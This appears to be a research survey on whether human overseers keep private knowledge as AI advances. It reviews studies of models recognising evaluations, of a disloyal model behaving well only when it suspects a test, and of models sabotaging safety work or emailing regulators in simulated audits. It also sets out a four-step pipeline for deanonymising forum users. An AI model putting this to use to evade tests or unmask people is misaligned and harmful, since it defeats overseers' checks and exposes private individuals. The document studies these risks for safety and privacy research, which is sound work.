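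Her advantage can continue to shrink even if the AI never improves again. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and in the basic model only human effort renews it. If *E* is each person's effort, *n* reflects how many people pool what they learn, and *d* is the amount of change from one generation to the next, then

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *nE*) + *d*

When people put less effort into learning, the next generation inherits less general knowledge. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, so that generation gains less from learning and puts even less effort into it.

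Whether this decline levels off depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it is above 4, a society keeps a high level of general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise its knowledge drifts toward zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge ends up at zero wherever it starts.

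The final collapse is abrupt. If the elasticity is 5, *d* = 1, and a society's general knowledge would settle at 87% of its maximum precision without AI, that level falls gradually to a little under a quarter of the maximum as the AI becomes more accurate. Any further improvement then causes the collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that near this point, better AI makes people's specific judgments worse, because the loss of human effort outweighs the improvement in advice. They consider having regulators add noise to AI advice to keep people learning.

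An elasticity of 4 is very high, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning would make people learn about a third less. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and do not estimate the elasticity, though they note that requirements such as years of medical training would keep it down. They cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, as evidence that AI is already reducing shared knowledge. However, programmers may be learning as much as before and posting less of it.

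The basic model also holds the AI's accuracy fixed while human knowledge disappears. If AI systems need new human knowledge to stay accurate, their advice would get worse and people would have more reason to learn, which might slow the collapse. AI can also produce general knowledge, for instance by finding proofs that a computer can check. When Acemoglu and colleagues add this to the model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero and people make more effort, but more accurate advice still reduces both knowledge and effort.

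### Which knowledge goes first

If people's advantage depends on access, as it does for Hayek and for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, they should lose it first in facts that are already recorded, then in skills whose practice is recorded. The advantage should last longer in rare cases and unrecorded conversations, and longest in reactions that people have not yet had. The knowledge-collapse model suggests a different order, in which people first lose the knowledge that takes the most effort to learn and helps them least once they have good advice.

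These predictions conflict over tacit skill. If Polanyi is right, a mechanic's ability to hear a failing bearing should stay private for a long time, at least where nobody records the sounds. But that ability takes years to develop, and few apprentices will bother to learn it if a sensor diagnoses bearings well enough. Crane's knowledge of the phone call could last longer than the mechanic's skill, because he got it just by answering the phone.

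People's knowledge of what they want may also be less secure than it seems. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people often work out their investment preferences while learning about finance. A saver who leaves everything to an AI agent may never find out how much risk she is willing to take, so she would have no private knowledge about it to contribute.

None of these theories predicts how fast these changes will happen. Nobody has measured *m* and *a* for real overseers, or what share of their decisions depends on unrecorded facts. Studies of expert decisions can estimate how much today's professionals know beyond the recorded data, but most of them trained before they could delegate the work to AI. If people are ceasing to acquire this knowledge, the loss should appear first among newer professionals.

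## Laboratory tests: can models tell a test from real use?

Engineers who test a model on an inbox of invented emails know the emails are fake, but the model has to work this out. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". They can measure it fairly easily because they know which cases are tests. It matters most when a model may have bad goals. If such a model can recognise tests, it can behave well in them and badly elsewhere, so its overseers learn little from the results.

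### Early tests of situational awareness

Evaluation awareness is part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its current circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge. In 2024 Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. In one question, the model has to choose whether it would be more practical for it to persuade someone by writing thoughtful replies or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty. In another kind, it has to pick which of two texts it is more likely to have written. All the models tested beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below people on some tasks.

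In one category, the model has to judge whether a short text, such as a request for a lecture on project planning, comes from a test or from real use. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, gave an adapted version of this category, along with many other tasks, to 18 models released up to 2025 and to 36 high-school students, doctoral students and engineers. By their count, this was the only task on which the median model beat the people. Models may have an advantage here because they have been exposed to far more benchmarks than most people have.

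Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, had already studied how a model might learn about a test before taking it. They trained models on statements about invented chatbots, for example that Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes it. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question about the weather. To pass, the model had to answer in German, although the prompt mentioned neither German nor Pangolin. Models failed when trained on a single wording of each statement but sometimes passed when trained on 300 paraphrases of each, and larger models passed more often.

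A model could use a published description of a safety test in the same way to learn which behaviour counts against it. Most later experiments measure only whether models recognise a test.

### Sorting transcripts

In 2025 Needham, Edkins and colleagues published a larger experiment on this question in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from benchmarks and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC in the 2025 experiment was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

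*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human baseline as about 0.92, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0.819. The lower figure may cover only chats, the type of transcript Nayan and colleagues used. The people, like the models, were guessing from the transcripts, so AUROC measures how much of a tester's private knowledge a reader can recover from the transcript.

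*EvalDetectBench* updates the experiment with newer benchmarks and models. Of its 746 transcripts, 413 come from benchmarks and 333 from real use, mostly public chats and coding sessions. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions. Some are directly about whether the conversation was an evaluation, and others are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

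Because models respond differently to how questions are worded, Li and colleagues assembled a pool of 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set for each model. This raised AUROC by as much as 0.08 over the fixed set of questions from 2025. There are more than 21,000 possible sets, so some of the gain could be luck. But in a trial with four models, the chosen questions did about as well as the fixed set or better on transcripts not used to choose them.

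The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. OpenAI's models improved from 0.78 (GPT-4.1) to 0.80 (GPT-5.1) and 0.83 (GPT-5.4), and Google's improved from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.87 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.89. Haiku is both the oldest and the smallest of the three, so its size rather than its age may explain its lower score. Four Chinese open models scored 0.78 to 0.81. The newest of the 12 models date from March 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

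The models sometimes disagreed about what counts as a test. One task asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and added, "We will also grade your final message." Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this sentence as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical because real workplaces also review work. GPT-5.4's answers also varied with the question asked about the same transcripts. For transcripts from two benchmarks, it nearly always answered that they came from a test suite, but almost never that their purpose was to measure a model.

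Li and colleagues also found a flaw that affects the whole method. Researchers usually take real-use transcripts from a mixture of models, and some models' transcripts look more real than others'. Li and colleagues measured this by having six models judge real coding sessions from all six. The judges wrongly classified sessions as tests 41% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, 53% for OpenAI's models and 60% for Google's. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, when ideally it would explain none.

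Most of this effect comes from the style of the replies. Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with only the user's first message and had each judge write its own reply. The differences shrank, and the requests made to Claude now looked the most like tests. Correcting for authorship raised the six models' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, so the uncorrected scores may be slightly too low.

Public transcripts have other weaknesses. People who publish their chats may not be typical users, and a company's own traffic may look quite different. Twenty of the 333 real-use transcripts came from a collection in which people tried to make a model misbehave, which many readers would call a test. Some of the benchmarks may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the models would recognise unpublished tests less easily.

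### What an AUROC of 0.89 would mean in use

More than half the transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* are tests. In real use tests are much rarer, and this changes what a model can conclude.

If the model's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for tests as for real interactions, the best result, 0.89, means that the two averages are 1.73 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly flags 15% of real interactions would then correctly flag 76% of tests. The normal distribution is an idealisation, since five answers can produce only six different scores.

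Now suppose that one interaction in 100 is a test. Out of 10,000 interactions, 100 are tests, and the model flags 76 of them. It also flags 1,485 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 76 of its 1,561 flags, or about 5%, are correct.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses more tests. The same calculation shows how much a better model would help:

| AUROC | Real interactions wrongly flagged | Tests flagged | Chance that a flagged interaction is a test |
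|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 15% | 76% | 5% |
| 0.89 | 1% | 28% | 22% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 90% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 50% | 34% |

In all four cases, a model that concluded it was being tested would usually be wrong. The overseer knows for certain whether it is a test, so the overseer still has a large informational advantage.

But a disloyal model could behave well whenever it flags an interaction as a possible test, even if it is not certain. With the threshold in the first row, it would behave well in 76% of tests and still be free to misbehave in 85% of real interactions. An overseer can respond by running many tests. If the model had an independent 76% chance of recognising each of ten tests, it would miss at least one 94% of the time. However, tests from the same laboratory often share giveaways, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise others.

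### When nobody asks

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. In ordinary use nobody asks, so the possibility may never come up, and the model has to act before it has seen the whole transcript. Asking also primes the model by suggesting that a test is likely. AUROC partly corrects for this, because it does not change if asking makes every transcript seem more test-like by the same amount. But it does not correct for a question that raises suspicion mainly about ambiguous cases, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

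Researchers therefore tend to treat models' scores when asked whether a transcript comes from a test as an upper limit on what those models would recognise unasked. This assumes that the models answer honestly. A model could misclassify transcripts to hide its evaluation awareness, and Li and colleagues know of no work that has tested for this.

Researchers usually treat verbalised awareness, in which a model states in its output or written reasoning that it may be in a test, as a lower limit on evaluation awareness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues measured it for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They put models in simulated research projects at an AI company, where the models could sabotage safety work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version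 of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

The models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned as if the situation were real, so mentioning a test does not show that a model believed it was in one. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning, so it may have suspected one without saying so.

The gap between the two limits can be very wide. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer for the model under test. They showed the tested model one of these simulated audits beside a real chat and asked which was more realistic. Opus 4.8 chose the real chat 98% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 99% of the time. Yet during the audits, GPT-5.5 very rarely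 mentioned that it might be in a test. The comparison is easier than it sounds, because the models were comparing an elaborate scenario with an ordinary conversation.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with white-box access can look inside a model for information that its output does not reveal, usually with a linear probe. They run two groups of prompts through the model, one implying a test and the other real use. They average the model's internal activations for each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction in activation space. They then score new prompts by how far their activations lie along that direction, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate tests from real use.

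Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, built such probes for 15 open models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and tested them on 400 texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The probes worked better on larger models, and the improvement followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplied the signal by about the same factor. But small choices affected the results. For one model, the signal was much stronger with the developer's standard chat format than with two alternatives. Chaudhary and colleagues also left out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, saying they might have seen benchmark data in training.

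In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no such law. Among the Qwen models, AUROC rose from 0.71 for the smallest to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. Two checks gave no sign that the models had memorised the texts. The highest score, 0.87, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, which did barely better than chance when Manek asked it directly. The two studies used mostly different models, so both results could be right, but a trend that holds only for some families of models is little help in predicting how the next family will behave.

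A probe may also be detecting a test's format rather than its purpose. Benchmarks have a distinctive format, such as a question with four answer options, that real conversations usually lack. Devbunova trained probes on one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using benchmark questions and ordinary chats, and then tried them on text whose format didn't match its purpose. The probes flagged as tests 94.5% of real users' requests that another model had rewritten in a benchmark format, but none of the test items that took the form of casual conversation.

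Devbunova then trained new probes on all four combinations of format and purpose. These wrongly flagged only 7% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. The model's activations therefore seem to contain some information about purpose, though the new probes may only have learned to recognise these datasets.

Format also explains much of how models answer when asked directly whether a chat is a test. Nayan and colleagues tried 37 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the chats from the 2025 experiment, and the best AUROC was 0.714. On Devbunova's four combinations the best was only 0.622, and one Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made more difference than size. It added between 0.05 and 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

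Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures related to evaluation awareness and found that only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. In that pair, models that were better at spotting tests in chats were less likely to change their response to a harmful request when the prompt described it as hypothetical, real or graded. This is mildly reassuring, because one might expect the opposite. But the models tested were much worse at spotting tests than the leading models, which may behave differently.

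*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models represent internally with what they write. In every model, a probe at the best layer separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. The models then answered 1,000 of the benchmark questions three times each. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test.

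The probe barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign. For four of the six models, its readings correlated with these signs no more strongly than those from a random direction. Even so, when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activations toward the test side of the probe, the model's answers showed more awareness of testing. So if a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. A probe's signal is also only weak evidence that the model will act on such recognition.

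Heidari and colleagues also traced the signal through the training of two Olmo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions. The signal was already present after the initial training on text, and it grew stronger when the developers trained the models as assistants. The result fits what Nayan and colleagues found about instruction tuning, and it suggests that models learn the distinction during ordinary training, without anyone trying to teach it.

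### From format to context

Overseers can disguise tests as chats, but this probably works less well on larger models, which seem to rely less on format to recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters, and about 60% of those given by the largest models. Roughly another 35% of the largest models' reasons involved inferring a prompt's purpose or remembering a known benchmark.

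A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured how much each token (a word or part of a word) affected the answers of two models. About 70% of the effect came from 5% of the tokens in the smaller model, compared with about 45% in the larger one. The larger model apparently relied more on the prompt as a whole.

Singh and Chaudhary then rewrote 200 prompts to make them look less like tests. This changed the answer from "test" to "real" in 47–60% of cases for the three smallest models, but only 39–48% for the other three. Also altering the models' activations raised the rate to about 70% on average. Overseers with white-box access to a model can do the same, but a model with altered activations may no longer behave as it would in real use.

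### Making tests harder to recognise

Overseers can also copy the whole setting of real use. Souly and colleagues built a simulation with Claude Code's tools and instructions, and gave it tasks from their coworkers' real use of Claude Code. They then asked Claude models to pick out the simulated session from a pair. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

The models were much better at telling a test from real use when the simulated task was a chance to sabotage safety research. Their reasoning often included comments on how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. So even when a good simulation makes the fake computer look real, the task still looks unusual.

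Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make the scenarios more convincing. Before each step of an audit, the simulator drafts several versions, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and picks the most lifelike. With this method, Opus 4.8 judged the audit more realistic than a real chat in 7% of comparisons, up from 2%, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%, up from 1%. Both models were still right more than nine times in ten. The gain was larger for Sonnet 4.6, from 10% to 26%. The method depends on honest advice from the copy, which a disloyal model might not give.

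The models behaved differently in the more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, after refusing more blatant versions of the same requests. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. But these audits were also subtler and put less pressure on the models, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the models being less aware that they were being tested.

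Making the steps more realistic also moved the audits away from the situations that the researchers wanted to test. This is hard to avoid when those situations are rare in real life. Souly and colleagues partly defend such tests by arguing that if the same tasks came up in real use, the model would suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test would still be a reasonable guide to its behaviour in real use. They thought that companies were probably not yet giving models such high-stakes tasks. If companies start to do so, the tasks will be weaker signs of a test, and overseers will have real examples to copy.

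## Laboratory tests: what models infer about people from the traces they leave

AI systems can also infer facts about people from what they write. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a commuter who complains online about a junction where she always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that she lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is particularly common. Keeping her address private wouldn't have prevented this, because the model didn't need it. People rarely delete old comments, so a better model may later infer things from them that no model could when the comments were written.

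Researchers have tested whether models can guess a writer's personal attributes, identify the person behind a pseudonymous account, and predict a particular person's answers or choices. Predicting answers and choices matters most for sign-off, because it concerns what an overseer wants.

### Guessing attributes from ordinary text

Staab and colleagues studied 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and inferred as many as they could of eight attributes of each writer, including age, income, location and place of birth. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the harder cases. Nine models then guessed the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. After a commercial anonymiser removed the place names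 it detected, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

The headline figure covers only attributes that the researchers had worked out themselves and were at least fairly sure of. There were 1,066 of these out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each profile), so GPT-4's correct answers covered about 22% of the possible attributes, even though the comments came from forums chosen because people there tend to reveal them. GPT-4 may also have guessed some of the other 3,094 correctly, but the researchers had nothing to check those guesses against.

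*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reran the method with a later model, GPT-4o, on 208 Reddit users who had given their age or sex in a tag next to their username. After the researchers removed comments that stated these facts directly, the method was right 92.1% of the time, though an age range counted as right if it contained the true age. The researchers also built a tool that cites the posts behind each guess, and it typically cited only about 3% of a person's posts. Someone who wanted to hide an attribute might therefore have to rewrite very little, but would need to know which posts revealed it.

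The results were less impressive for people outside the usual Reddit population. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who reported their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to infer these attributes from the rest. They scored the inferences with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false positives.

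| Attribute | Always guessing the most common category | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The model relied heavily on stereotypes, such as the idea that people who ask technical questions are men. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. The researchers also had it infer how 212 Indian volunteers had voted, and its F1 score was only 0.52. Newer models would probably do better. But if a system relies on stereotypes, an overseer who doesn't fit them keeps more of her private knowledge, and the system may act on wrong inferences about her until she corrects them.

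Often a system doesn't need to infer personal information because people state it directly. In the unfiltered histories, 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits.

Attributes such as age or home town are useful mainly as a starting point, because they help a system identify someone and guess what similar people want. They would not have helped an agent decide whether to delete Crane's database.

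### Putting a name to a pseudonym

A system that can identify the writer of one text can look up whatever else that person has published. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts and strip out names, links and usernames, then gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess in 86 cases. It identified 67% of all targets (its recall), and 90% of its guesses were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

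They also built a system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises what each account's posts reveal about its owner.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A second model picks the likeliest of the 100 or declines to choose.
4. A stronger model checks the pair and states its confidence, and the system discards matches below a chosen threshold.

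Recall was 45.1% with the threshold set for 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the classic method, which researchers had developed to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The classic method does much better on the kind of structured data it was designed for. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that it recovered 56.0% of identities from very sparse Netflix data, while AI agents recovered 79.2%. The larger advance is that models can now recover identities from ordinary prose.

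Recall would probably be lower for people who want to stay anonymous, since these Hacker News users had published their own LinkedIn pages. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that precision should fall less, because a well-calibrated system can decline to guess when it has little evidence.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) illustrates how much identification rates depend on which people are tested. Wen and Li searched for the people behind all 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had released about the use of AI at work, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has the list of names, so the true number of identifiable people may be higher. To test against known answers, they generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The best five of 15 set-ups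 named 47–48% of these people. For six of the set-ups with web search, answers marked high-confidence were right 89–97% of the time. Much of the difference between 3.4% and 48% is probably due to how much the people had published about themselves.

An AI agent at work usually knows its overseer's name already, so it gains most from linking her to things she wrote elsewhere under another name. The same methods could expose a tester who poses as an ordinary customer. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tried to match unlabelled chatbot conversations to known users. It correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 programmers, but for no more than about 10% of users in a larger, general sample. Pseudonyms may therefore give less protection than expected to a safety team that reuses a few testers for coding tasks.

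### Predicting a particular person's answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate individuals. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then took a personality test, played games for real money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A model received each person's interview, survey answers or both, without the answers it had to predict, and responded as that person.

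People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. If a model matches 72 of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 72% and its normalised accuracy is 72/80, or 90%. The first version of Park and colleagues' study reported 85%, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure was normalised, not raw.

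In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations. The table gives the simulations' raw accuracy on the survey and their normalised accuracy, which is each average divided by 79.5%.

| Source of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
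| Model given only demographics (age, gender, race and so on) | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would earn a normalised score of 75%. The best simulation scored 92%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency. A smaller open model did slightly better, with a raw accuracy of 75.2%, after the researchers trained it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. A company with records of many overseers' past decisions could train a model in a similar way.

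Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. If someone answers a question at random, saying yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time, two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 118% (80/68).

In games played for money, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with the most information was off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 when the sample average was used as the prediction for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value but not how they act when their own money or reputation is at stake. The negative result is especially notable because three of the researchers have since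 co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results from "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. Each twin was given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers then recruited the same people for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale, with 1 for a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographics, 0.734 for one told nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

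The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. This correlation was somewhat higher than the 0.145 from demographics alone, which suggests that the twins captured a little information about individuals. Twins built from the same data had earlier achieved a normalised accuracy of 88% on more familiar questions, so a model can have a high normalised score while capturing little about individuals.

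Later work on the same data suggests that the twins had enough information but used it badly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of a person's own answers added. But in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model's rate of exact matches on questions about product prices rose from about 57% to 62% when it used selected relevant evidence instead of the full survey.

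Park and colleagues' results probably differ from Peng and colleagues' for several reasons, including the models they used and how closely the questions resembled the information the model had been given. Park and colleagues' interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions were about unfamiliar situations. If this difference in the questions is the main reason, an agent that has seen an engineer approve hundreds of small code changes might predict her next approval well but predict poorly how she would respond to a proposal to abandon the product.

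### Does a person know her next choice better than a model does?

The fairest test would ask a person and a model to each predict the person's later choice, then compare both predictions with what the person chose. Park and colleagues' retest is an imperfect substitute because it treats a person's first answer as a forecast of their second. By that measure, people still predicted themselves better than the model did, with 79.5% accuracy against 72.8% on the survey and a smaller error in the games.

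But a system that has recorded a person's first answer to a question can predict her second by repeating the first, and it will be right exactly as often as she is consistent. Her advantage is therefore in questions she hasn't answered before and in changes of mind that leave no trace.

People also mispredict their own behaviour. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital health coaching, cites the optimism bias, people's tendency to expect too much of themselves and their future. In the study, language models and human raters also predicted how people in written scenarios would behave. The models' predictions were about as useful as the raters', but both were less useful than data on real behaviour, apparently because imagining an action differs from carrying it out. This is only indirect evidence about self-prediction, since the raters were predicting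 other people's behaviour.

If a woman tells a coaching agent that she will run every morning, the agent may predict her running better from last month's records than from what she says. But the records don't show whether she wants to keep trying. If she does, the agent should not cancel her training plan just because it expects her to skip most of the runs. People could therefore still have private knowledge of what they want, provided that they know it themselves, even as AI systems get better at predicting what they do.

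On average, participants in Park and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. Some of these changes could be due to misreading or badly worded questions, but some people may not yet have had a settled view to report. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998), which *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites, Bettman, Luce and Payne argue that consumers often construct their preferences when they choose, in ways that depend on the task and the options.

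If this is right, asking an overseer in advance what she will want may be no more reliable than asking a model, and she has to see the actual proposal, as with Crane's booking page. But whoever writes the proposal can influence her reaction. An agent that words its own requests for sign-off could get better at predicting her answers without learning anything more about her, by presenting the options to favour one of them.

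### People and decisions the tests leave out

Most of these results come from people who leave a lot of text. Lermen and colleagues also tried to link the same users across different Reddit film forums. At 90% precision, they identified 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both places, but only 3.1% of those with one film in common. Zaman and Garimella excluded people with ten or fewer messages. Many overseers share their most useful knowledge in speech, but *SPARC* (2026) notes that earlier datasets for inferring personal attributes covered only written social-media posts. Crane's phone call would leave a trace only if he then did something a system could detect, such as opening last year's bookings.

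Few of the people in these tests were trying to hide. Wen and Li simulated concealment by editing interviews. Masking names and other identifying terms did little. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of a sample of interviews whose speakers models had already identified before masking. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving average accuracy, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. An overseer could use this method to mislead a system about who she is, but the system will also make worse decisions if it relies on the same details to help her.

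Wen and Li also instructed models to protect privacy, which cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had found it while searching. An overseer therefore can't assume that a fact is still private just because a system doesn't mention it.

The tests provide the least evidence about rare, high-stakes decisions. Nothing was at stake for participants in the surveys, and the games in Park and colleagues' study paid a bonus of at most $10. In medicine, relatives sometimes have to decide about life support for a patient who can no longer speak. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), even close relatives rarely predict patients' wishes with more than 68% accuracy, and a model built on the patient's own data should do much better. There is reason to doubt this, because digital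 twins did poorly on unfamiliar questions and two-hour interviews did not improve predictions of choices with even a few dollars at stake.

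## Laboratory tests: can knowledge be deliberately kept from a model?

People usually don't think about leaving the traces that models learn from. But overseers who know in advance what they want to hide can remove it from the training data, keep it on a locked computer, encrypt it, never write it down, or put off a decision until the last moment.

### Leaving oversight out of the training data

By 2023 some safety researchers were arguing that developers should remove alignment research, and perhaps machine-learning papers, from their models' training text. A model with bad goals could reliably deceive its overseers only if it knew a good deal about itself, them and how they check it. It could probably piece this together from the whole internet, but not from text that hardly mentions these topics.

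Many researchers want AI systems to help with alignment research, and the proposal's supporters acknowledged that an assistant that had read none of it would be less useful. They suggested training a model without this material, testing it, and teaching it the field only if it seemed safe, while still withholding the exact test procedures. They also accepted that removing machine-learning papers might make a model less capable in general, but they expected this effect to be small. A very capable model might infer what was missing, they conceded, but they thought filtering was still worth trying.

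Cam Tice (2026), who works with the research group Geodesic, makes a narrower case in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*. Tice suggests that developers of potentially dangerous models filter out details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms. This could make "metagaming", Tice's term for a model's reasoning about how its developers train and grade it, less useful to the model, and so help overseers catch bad behaviour in the short term. Tice is confident that filtering would be somewhat useful, but says the reasons rely heavily on intuition and wants more experiments before anyone makes formal recommendations. Geodesic is running some. Developers may hesitate to keep models ignorant of the subject, however, because models can help with work on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote the first draft of the post from Tice's notes.

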